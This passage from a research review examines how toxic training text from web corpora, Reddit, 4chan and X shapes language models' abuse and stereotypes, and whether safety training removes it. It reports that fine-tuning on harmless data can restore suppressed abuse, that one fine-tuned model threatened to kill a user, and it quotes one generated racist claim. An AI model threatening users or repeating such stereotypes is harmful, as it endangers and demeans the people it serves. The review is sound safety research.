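Toxic output fell steadily as the filter became stricter, although removing only the most toxic 2.3 per cent of C4 made no difference. The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output but also removed 39 per cent of the corpus. On the Pile, a filter of the same strictness cut toxic output by about 31 per cent.

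Shrinking the corpus is unlikely to make a model less toxic by itself. When Longpre and colleagues removed all computer code and mathematics from the Pile, about 19 per cent of the text, toxic output hardly changed (+0.6 per cent). When they removed documents with scores above 0.5, also about 19 per cent of the text, toxic output fell by 26.7 per cent.

The experiment can't separate the effect of hate speech from the effect of coarse language. At the 0.5 threshold, the filter removed about 24 per cent of C4, whereas the Microsoft audit found that 2.1 per cent of pages promoted something harmful. The experiment and the audit used different versions of C4, but much of what the filter removed was probably swearing, sexual content or harmless text that Perspective misjudged.

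The prompts about gender, race and religion come closest to a test of discrimination. The share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent with the strictest filter, a drop well beyond the margin of error. Both figures are averages over all the groups in the prompts. If a model produced abuse about Muslims three times as often as about Christians before filtering, that ratio could be the same afterwards, even if both rates fell.

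Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, most clearly on the hardest examples. On the fourth round of DynaHate, a test collection built over several rounds to be difficult for classifiers, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, the collection of mostly slur-free statements about minorities, it lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2. The models that recognised toxicity best were those trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed, and they also wrote the most toxic text. A platform that wanted a model for moderation would have to weigh better recognition against more toxic output.

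Models trained with the strictest filter also scored an average of 2.7 per cent lower on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply be because those models had less text to learn from.

### Quality filters can make a model more toxic

Quality filters, which keep text that resembles sources such as Wikipedia and books, can make a model's output more toxic. Longpre and colleagues tested the quality classifier that Google had used for its models PaLM and GLaM. At four levels of strictness, filtering C4 with it raised toxic output by between 7 and 11 per cent. It also improved the models' answers to most kinds of questions.

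Books may be part of the explanation. In the Pile, they scored high for quality but also contained more profanity, sexual content and toxicity than the other sources. A classifier that favours text resembling books could therefore favour strong language. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7 per cent.

The increases are also small compared with the uncertainty. For prompts about groups, the margins of error for the filtered and unfiltered models overlap. The paper gives two different figures for unfiltered C4 on this test, 3.9 per cent in the toxicity results and 3.4 per cent in the quality results. That discrepancy alone would change the combined score for toxic output by 4 to 5 per cent. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the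 results vary between runs. The finding supports the modest conclusion that quality filtering is no substitute for a filter aimed at abuse.

### What removing "social" text showed

Longpre and colleagues also divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained a model without each of them. When they removed the kind called "social", toxic output rose by 0.4 per cent, which is practically no change. It should have fallen if social media were a major cause of toxic output.

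This says very little about social media, because the "social" text contained no posts from Reddit, X or Facebook. It consisted of:

- chat logs from Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system
- proceedings of the European Parliament
- emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company
- film, television and YouTube subtitles
- Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and technology companies

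Only Hacker News and the chat logs resemble an online forum, and neither is known for the kind of harassment minorities face on large platforms. The category also made up 1.2 per cent of the text.

The "OpenWeb" source, which holds pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, was a better stand-in for social media. Removing it lowered toxic output by 5.2 per cent, although it made up only 6.9 per cent of the text. Removing books, which made up a similar share, lowered toxic output by 6.2 per cent, and removing the much larger Common Crawl portion lowered it by 2.1 per cent.

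| Source removed from the Pile | Share of the text | Change in toxic output | Change in ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages upvoted on Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| "Social" | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% |

The result for Reddit-linked pages calls for some caution. RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts from a similar collection of pages, so a model trained without such pages may have continued the prompts differently for reasons unrelated to abuse. The pages are also mostly news and other websites, not Reddit users' own words. Removing Wikipedia, only 2.1 per cent of the text, apparently changed toxic output by 4.2 per cent, so some of these differences may be chance.

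### Removing toxic sentences and measuring stereotypes

Trhlik and colleagues (2026) tested how toxic training text affects a model's stereotypes, rather than how toxic its output is. They used the same kind of small, BERT-like model and the same corpus as in their experiment with gendered words. Although the corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, automatic classifiers marked 3.39 per cent of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language.

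The researchers compared the ordinary corpus with three altered ones and trained all the models for the same number of steps. They measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Removed all toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Removed as many non-toxic sentences | Did not fall as much | Slightly lower |
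| Had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences | Only a little lower | Slightly higher |

The second row is the control that most filtering studies lack. Removing any 3 per cent of the corpus slightly weakened the model's language ability, but removing toxic sentences reduced bias more than the control did. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that toxicity itself contributes to stereotypes. They show the size of the changes only in a graph, so the effect is hard to compare with those in other studies.

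Another possible explanation is that removing toxic sentences also reduced how often the corpus mentions women, ethnic groups or sexuality, since toxic sentences probably mention them more often than random sentences do. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to remove harmless sentences that mention these subjects equally often.

Bias fell more when the toxic sentences were removed than when Llama rewrote them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they told Llama to make each sentence non-toxic "without changing its meaning". If a sentence insulted women as stupid, a faithful rewrite could express the same view in polite words, and a model could learn the stereotype from it just as well.

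The researchers do not report repeating the toxicity experiment with different random starting points, though they did this for one of their other experiments and got consistent results. The small model seems a reasonable substitute for BERT, because the two models' scores changed in very similar ways across a range of other methods for reducing bias (a correlation of 0.98). The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods, which others should then test on larger models.

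### Training on one online community at a time

The studies so far sorted text by its toxicity score. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, compared real communities instead. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on between 1.4 and 2.8 million pairs of posts and replies from each of six sources:

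- WallStreetBets, a subreddit about trading shares
- several subreddits about cryptocurrency
- posts and comments about COVID-19 from all of Reddit
- NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to pandemic restrictions, which Reddit later banned
- Ummah, a Muslim forum
- ChristianChat, a Christian forum

(GPT-4chan is a better-known example of a model fine-tuned on a single forum.)

The researchers then gave every model 266 prompts about 15 groups of people (for example, "What is your opinion on…?"). Each model answered each prompt 50 times. One classifier rated the answers' toxicity from 0 to 1, and another rated their sentiment from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

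Averaging the toxicity figures over all 15 groups shows how abusive each model was in general. Subtracting the figure for one group from that for another shows how unequally it treated them:

| Model | Average toxicity | Black people compared with white people | Jews compared with Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, before fine-tuning | 0.060 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| ChristianChat | 0.062 | −0.010 | +0.028 |
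| Ummah | 0.079 | +0.009 | +0.006 |
| COVID-19 | 0.139 | +0.009 | −0.028 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.159 | +0.024 | −0.030 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.204 | +0.055 | +0.090 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.403 | +0.005 | −0.054 |

The WallStreetBets model was by far the most toxic, but it was about equally toxic towards Black and white people. The NoNewNormal model was only half as toxic, yet it had the largest gaps in toxicity against Black people and Jews. In one answer about African Americans, it generated the claim that Black people were too stupid to use a computer. Wald and Pfahler stress that such extreme examples are not typical of the models' output. They advise comparing the gaps within each model rather than overall toxicity, since some communities discuss grimmer subjects, such as a disease.

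A community where everyone swears at everyone may get a higher toxicity score than one that is hostile mainly to minorities. A developer who uses these scores to decide which communities to leave out of a corpus may therefore keep the more discriminatory one. If a developer removed only the most toxic source in this comparison, the source that produced the model with the widest racial and religious gaps would remain.

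Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same group. The WallStreetBets model's answers had a more positive sentiment for Jews (0.078) than for Christians (−0.059) or Muslims (−0.066). Yet the same model had the highest score for Jews of all seven models on a separate measure of attacks on a person's identity. The average sentiment could be favourable even if a few answers were very hostile.

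The religious forums provide the clearest sign that a community's views affect the model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-Neo's sentiment was 0.300 for Christians and 0.170 for Muslims. Fine-tuning on ChristianChat widened this gap, with 0.316 for Christians and 0.080 for Muslims. Fine-tuning on Ummah nearly closed it, with 0.174 for Christians and 0.143 for Muslims. Training on social media text can thus reduce a model's existing prejudice if the text comes from people who don't share it.

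Wald and Pfahler did not report how much abuse each community's posts contained, so we can't tell from the results how a model's toxicity depends on the share of abuse. They also trained only one model per community. The word "gay" alone raised the toxicity score, as it does with Perspective, and "poor" lowered the sentiment score, so answers that merely repeated these words looked hostile. This affects comparisons between models less than comparisons between groups such as gay and straight people, because every model received the same prompts.

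Nearly every answer from the WallStreetBets model contained abuse or was about banning someone from Reddit. The answers about bans presumably came from moderators' announcements in the training text, or from users' comments about them. A corpus from a moderated forum can therefore include text about moderation as well as the posts that moderators left up.

A model's training text can also change which groups it protects. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of models on left-leaning or right-leaning text from Reddit and the news. The resulting models differed in how well they detected hate against different groups. This early result suggests that a platform should test a moderation model separately for each group, because a good average could hide poor detection for some of them.

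### Popular posts from X

Only one of these experiments, reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), used posts from X. The researchers tested whether trivial, attention-grabbing posts damage language models, as some people believe they damage human minds. They took the posts from a sample of a million, written between 2021 and 2023, and sorted them in two ways.

The first method classified posts by popularity and length. "Junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. In the second method, GPT-4o mini classified posts by content, labelling them as junk if they contained, for instance, conspiracy theories, clickbait or exaggerated claims. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 76 per cent of cases.

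The researchers continued pretraining four models on 1.22 million tokens of junk or control posts, going through the posts three times. The models were Llama 3 8B, two versions of Qwen 2.5 and one of Qwen 3, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. All four had already been post-trained. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned each model on instructions and answers.

They then tested whether the models complied with harmful requests, using two collections called AdvBench and HH-RLHF. GPT-4o rated how harmful the answers were, on a scale rescaled to a maximum of 100. A personality test asked the models to choose what to do in everyday situations. These are the results for Llama 3 with the first method of sorting:

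| Score out of 100 | No posts | Long, ignored posts (control) | Short, popular posts (junk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, AdvBench | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Harmfulness, HH-RLHF | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

Short, popular posts made Llama 3 worse on every measure. But the control posts also increased the harmfulness scores and raised psychopathy from 2.2 to 39.7, about half the increase seen with the short, popular posts. So part of the damage came from training on posts of either kind, not from their popularity. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. Narcissism fell after training on the control posts.

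The researchers also trained Llama 3 on mixtures of the two kinds of post. If junk posts caused the change in personality, the psychopathy score should rise steadily with their share. The score was 39.7 with no junk, 29.4 at 50 per cent junk, 74.1 at 80 per cent and 75.7 at 100 per cent. It rose overall, but the drop at 50 per cent suggests that the score is unstable.

The personality result did not appear in every model either. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the psychopathy score stayed below 3 in every mixture. Its AdvBench score was almost the same after the control posts (43.2) as after the junk (44.4), although its HH-RLHF score rose from 51.0 to 61.8. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, behaved more like Llama 3 on AdvBench, where its score rose from 71.2 to 88.0.

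The researchers also sorted posts by length alone and by popularity alone, to separate the two ingredients of "junk". Training on short posts rather than long ones raised Llama 3's AdvBench score by 28.6 points, while training on popular posts rather than less popular ones raised it by 6.4 points. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to be linked to short posts. A model trained on very short texts may lose some of its habit of writing a considered refusal, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Popularity had a larger effect than length on reasoning.

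Selecting posts by content brought almost no benefit on AdvBench. After GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, Llama 3 scored 84.4 when trained on the junk and 83.8 when trained on the supposedly high-quality posts, compared with 61.4 when trained on neither.

The experiment behind the news of a model turning psychopathic after reading X did not test whether abusive posts create abusive models. Popular posts are not necessarily abusive, and unpopular ones can be full of hate. The researchers did not measure how much hate speech either set contained. They also did not test whether the models became more prejudiced against any group, and a model that more readily explains how to commit a crime is not necessarily more racist.

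### The experiments compared

| Study | What varied | Models | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, 2020 (early) | Further training on toxic or non-toxic web pages | GPT-2, about 117 million parameters | Toxic output | Toxic pages raised it sharply; non-toxic pages lowered it |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2023 (early) | Filters and sources in the pretraining corpus | 28 models, 1.5 billion parameters | Toxic output; ability to recognise toxicity | Toxicity filters lowered both; quality filters tended to raise both |
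| Wald and Pfahler, 2023 (early) | Online community used for fine-tuning | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | Toxicity and sentiment towards 15 groups | Toxicity rose to very different degrees; gaps between groups grew or shrank |
| Xing and colleagues, 2025 | Length and popularity, or quality, of posts from X | Four models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Harmful answers, personality, reasoning | Short, popular posts mostly made scores worse; control posts also did some harm |
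| Trhlik and colleagues, 2026 | Toxic sentences removed or rewritten | Small model similar to BERT | Stereotypes | Removal reduced them; rewriting helped little |

The studies used different kinds of text and different tests, so their effect sizes are not comparable. Their agreement about toxic output is still fairly strong evidence, because it holds across further training, pretraining from scratch and fine-tuning. The evidence on stereotypes comes mainly from one small model, and the evidence on gaps between groups comes mainly from six fine-tuned models.

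### How close the experiments come to moderation

Platform moderation differs from all of these interventions because moderators miss most hate but can influence who keeps posting. None of the experiments in the table compared posts from the same platform under stricter and looser rules.

Wald and Pfahler compared models trained on text from different online communities, including NoNewNormal, which Reddit banned. But NoNewNormal also differed from the others in its subject and members, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a ban. Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained models with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with very little moderation, mainly to study how the models respond to later safety training.

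Longpre and colleagues' mildest filters are the best guide to the effect of a change in moderation, because they are closest to it in scale. Removing the most toxic 2.3 per cent of C4 did not reduce toxic output, and removing the most toxic 0.9 per cent of the Pile reduced it by only 1.9 per cent. The illustrative estimate for Twitter is that hateful posts rose from 0.29 to about 0.40 per cent of the total after its sale. That rise, about 0.11 percentage points, is roughly a twentieth of the share removed from C4. If these results carry over, a change in moderation of that size would have little effect on a model's average toxicity.

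These findings may not carry over in every case. Perspective tends to give its highest scores to text with obvious swearing, while a change in platform rules may mostly affect one kind of hostility, such as hostility toward transgender people. A test of overall toxicity could therefore miss a change in how a model writes about that group. Recent posts from a single platform would also probably have more influence if a company used them for continual pretraining or fine-tuning than if they were spread through a corpus of trillions of tokens.

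Researchers could test the effect of moderation more directly with data that already exist. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found slightly lower toxicity scores in the later versions. But they used the models to study how training text becomes outdated, through tasks such as classifying news articles and tweets. Xing and colleagues used posts from before and after the sale of Twitter, but sorted them by length, popularity and quality. Researchers could train one model on posts from before the sale and another on an equal number from afterwards, matched by subject, and compare what the two models write about each social group.

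## Can safety training undo what a model learned from abusive text?

Safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful answers, can make a model write far less abuse. But it seems to suppress the behaviour more than it removes what the model learned, and further training on harmless text can bring much of the abuse back. Some researchers conclude that developers should deal with abusive text during pretraining. Others have found that, after safety training, a small model trained on some abuse can score as less toxic than one trained on clean text.

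### How much post-training helps

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared base models from Google and Meta with the versions the companies had post-trained to follow instructions. They used 2,400 prompts, including 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Their classifier is designed to detect abuse aimed at groups, so it comes closer to measuring discrimination than Perspective does. They then fine-tuned the post-trained versions on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content.

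| Share of toxic answers | Base model | After the company's post-training | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

In three of the four models, further training on harmless examples undid most or all of the improvement. Post-trained Gemma 2 2B gave toxic answers to 1 in 100 prompts about race and 1 in 100 about religion, and both rates rose to 10 in 100 after the further training. Meta's post-training reduced Llama 2's overall rate of toxic answers by about a third, but its rate on the prompts about gender rose from 7 to 15 in 100, though with so few prompts that rise could be due to chance.

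Larger commercial models can change in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on Dolly, GPT-4o mini threatened to kill a user for voting. A test that only counts refusals could miss this, because a model may refuse most harmful requests and still respond abusively to the few it answers.

Post-training seems to reduce stereotypes less than it reduces open abuse. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked social biases across more than 780 saved versions of models from several families. The biases appeared very early in pretraining and then stayed largely stable, although post-training slightly shifted some types. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback improved models' overt associations with African Americans but hardly changed their covert ones. A low toxicity score after post-training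 is therefore weak evidence that a model's stereotypes are gone.

### Why the abuse can return

Much of the research on this question uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The developer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log (P(y₊) / P₀(y₊)) − log (P(y₋) / P₀(y₋))])

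P is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the differences count. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than in the original model. Because the loss depends only on these probabilities, a model can reach a low loss and still be able to produce the rejected answers.

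Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the ability to produce toxic text inside a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights that promoted insults and swearwords hardly changed. The model had learned many small adjustments that made those weights less active, and the researchers could easily reverse the effect.

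Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied this model and three larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B. They too found that DPO barely changed the weights, but corrected part of the explanation. The weights most closely tied to toxicity accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Roughly half of the neurons (the network's basic units) moved away from toxicity and the others towards it, and the reduction was the net effect.

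The return of abuse after a little harmless training is better evidence that the ability to produce it survived than nearly identical weights are, since many small weight changes can add up to a large one. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call such reversals "elasticity". When they fine-tuned post-trained models in the opposite direction, the models quickly moved back towards the patterns of their pretraining text. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they attribute this to the pretraining corpus being vastly larger than the post-training data and so having a much stronger influence. Their theory also predicts that more thoroughly post-trained models revert faster.

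Elasticity can't explain all the results from Hawkins and colleagues. After training on Dolly, Gemma 2B was more toxic than the base model, so it did more than return to its starting point.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue from this research that if post-training can't erase toxicity, strengthening the model's internal concept of toxicity may help post-training control it more precisely.

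The argument relies on the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units along the line for medicine, which could make answers about health worse. If the overlap were 0.2, they would move only 0.2 units along that line.

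The researchers first trained a tiny network with four dimensions on twelve artificial patterns. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement of these patterns fell towards the average.

The researchers then pretrained models with 1 billion parameters, using the open Olmo design. Every model received the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, which served as the clean text. They added posts from the forum 4chan in steps of 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent of the training mixture, and trained two models for each mixture. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, a loss of clean text cannot explain the results.

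They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The simplest was a prompt telling the model to be respectful and avoid stereotypes. They also used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, DPO, and steering, which is not training because it shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction during writing without changing the weights. The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

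| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean model | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean model | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

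Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model that received the same treatment. Supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either model, while DPO worked far better on the 4chan model.

Strong steering produced the lowest scores, but it also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. The model's average loss on them rose from 2.62 to 3.23, an increase in uncertainty equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens instead of 14. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65, and DPO raised it to 2.73.

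Adding more 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was 33.9 when the share of 4chan text was 5 per cent, 27.5 at 10 per cent, 26.9 at 15 per cent and 29.3 at 20 per cent. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 per cent. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment, as it may differ for other models.

### Weaknesses of the 4chan experiment

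The evidence for the proposed mechanism is indirect. Li and colleagues tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training simple classifiers on their activations to pick out the toxic statements in ToxiGen. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan data than for the clean one, though more of its classifiers were especially accurate. Toxicity was therefore somewhat easier to detect in its activations, but this doesn't show that toxicity overlapped less with other concepts, which the researchers measured only in the tiny network.

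The researchers' word lists suggest that the toxicity direction still overlapped with words for identity groups. The 50 tokens closest to that direction in the 4chan model included "Jew" and "Jews", alongside insults such as "stupid". The closest tokens in the clean model included "Gay". Steering a model away from such a direction might make it less likely to mention these groups, which would lower its toxicity score without making it fairer. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

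DPO had surprisingly little effect on the clean model. Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences, whereas Lee and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's toxicity with preference pairs made to reduce it. A developer who used similar pairs on a clean model might close much of the gap with the 4chan model. The 4chan model's advantage also depends on the test. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model worsened prediction by similar amounts, and the two models' toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts were almost equal (13.3 for the clean model and 14.3 for the 4chan model). On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8.

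The study also had no comparison model trained with the same amount of harmless forum text, so part of the benefit might have come from training on more conversation. A share of 10 per cent is also far above the one document in 2,000 that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated to be extremist or hateful in Dolma. The experiment therefore provides little support for leaving the abuse in an ordinary web corpus.

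The choice of test matters most when measuring discrimination. Perspective often misses politely worded prejudice, and the published scores are averages over all the groups in ToxiGen. Li and colleagues did not measure covert bias. After DPO, a model trained on 4chan could avoid insults but still judge job applicants by stereotypes it learned from the forum.

They also did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on harmless examples. They tried an automated method of provoking harmful answers, which succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 prompts with the strongly steered clean model and on 38.5 per cent with the strongly steered 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts and could be due to chance.

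### Larger and later experiments

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 4chan experiment with a larger model. The closest support comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They used classifiers to rate web pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of those pages. They then gave the models safety training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

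| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safe pages, plus risky pages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Right after safety training, all the models that Maini and colleagues compared refused nearly every harmful request. The differences between the models showed only after further training on mathematics, so a check at release would have missed them. Maini and colleagues sum up the problem as "alignment is *not* unlearning". They suggest that a model trained only on safe pages never learns how to respond to harmful material.

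The rewritten pages differ from raw abuse. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is painful and how it is connected to racism. The table is therefore stronger evidence for explaining harmful material than for leaving it unchanged. The tests also measured compliance with harmful requests in general, not prejudice.

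Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when rewritten pages and refusals entered the training text. Their base models were least safe when trained only on safe pages. With ordinary decoding, they were safest when the rewritten pages and refusals first appeared 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training. But the models that had them from the start separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their activations.

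The cleanest internal separation did not produce the safest output, which complicates the mechanism that Li and colleagues propose. The separation did help when Sam and colleagues used a decoding method that relied on it, dropping continuations the model associated with a warning label. Li and colleagues similarly found large gains from steering, which uses the toxicity direction, and small gains from supervised fine-tuning, which does not. A clearer concept of toxicity may therefore mainly help developers whose safety methods use it.

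In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. However, when the same researchers tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues, those models did not consistently withstand hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

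O'Brien and colleagues think the difference arises because dangerous biology requires precise facts that appear in few documents, while toxicity is a tendency that requires no special knowledge. A model can form an insult from ordinary words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a related explanation. In its experiments, removing medical tokens from the pretraining text made it easy to train a model to refuse medical questions, because the model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognise toxic text that way, because the same words also occur in harmless text.

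### Learning from toxic posts without imitating them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid the choice between keeping and removing abuse. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), changes the pretraining loss for tokens that a classifier has marked as risky:

L = −Σ [(1 − rᵢ) log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) + rᵢ fᵢ]

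Here rᵢ is 1 for a risky token and 0 for any other, so harmless tokens have the usual loss. The researchers tested two versions of fᵢ. In the masked version, fᵢ is zero, and the model gets neither reward nor penalty for predicting the risky token. In the unlikelihood version, fᵢ is log(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives the token. The penalty grows with P, so training lowers the probability of risky tokens. If P is 40 per cent, the penalty is 0.51, and if P is 1 per cent, it is 0.01.

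Both versions keep the risky tokens in the model's input. Suppose a Reddit user posts an insult about immigrants and adds, "Moderators will probably delete this." The model does not learn to write the insult, but it can use the insult to predict the second sentence. To do so, it has to learn something about what the insult means and how people respond to it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on social media text. They took a nearly finished OLMo model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on a final 4 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of which came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. For comparison, they also tried training on the same documents in the ordinary way and training on only the harmless sentences from them. They ran each method three times.

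Ordinary training on the toxic documents produced by far the most toxic output. Both versions of SLUNG wrote much less toxic text than that model and were also better at recognising toxic comments. The original OLMo, which had not received the Reddit documents, wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognising it. These differences remained after a round of instruction tuning. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic sentences and not just from Reddit's style. (The 4chan study has no such comparison.)

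The masked version still generated more toxic text when the researchers increased the toxic training text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, though the increase was much smaller than with ordinary training. The unlikelihood version became slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged ordinary language typical of Reddit.

The result depends on the classifier that marks the risky sentences. If it misses a polite claim that one religion's followers are dishonest, the model learns to write that claim like any other sentence. If it marks harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, the model may learn to avoid them. A second experiment suggests that such avoidance can be strong. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The models then gave a name in only 4 per cent of their answers,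 compared with 34 per cent after ordinary training, although the training had not penalised using names.

The researchers did not test for stereotypes or check whether later fine-tuning would bring out the abuse. They lacked the computing power to use the method from the start of pretraining and left that to future work.

### Filter early, or keep and control?

The case for acting early is that what models learn in pretraining persists. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* concludes that developers need to intervene at that stage to reduce bias effectively. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting toxic sentences reduced a small model's stereotypes, which also supports early intervention. If post-trained models tend to drift back towards their pretraining text, a model pretrained on filtered text should also stay more civil when a company adapts it for its own use.

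Li and colleagues would keep some toxic text, and think developers should judge pretraining text by how the model behaves after post-training. Wang and colleagues would also keep toxic text, but train on it with a different loss. Both groups cite Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. If Li and Wang's groups are right, then after the same safety training, a model that has learned from some abuse will recognise more of it and write less than a model trained on filtered text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to give a model better general ability than training directly on Common Crawl, but it did not examine prejudice.

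Both predictions could be right, but at different times. A model trained on 4chan might be more civil at release than one trained on clean data, yet more abusive after a customer fine-tunes it. To find out, researchers would need to give both models the same safety training, fine-tune them on harmless text, and measure bias, including covert bias, separately for each group. Maini and colleagues' results are already evidence against the simplest form of filtering, since the model trained only on the safest pages handled harmful requests worst.

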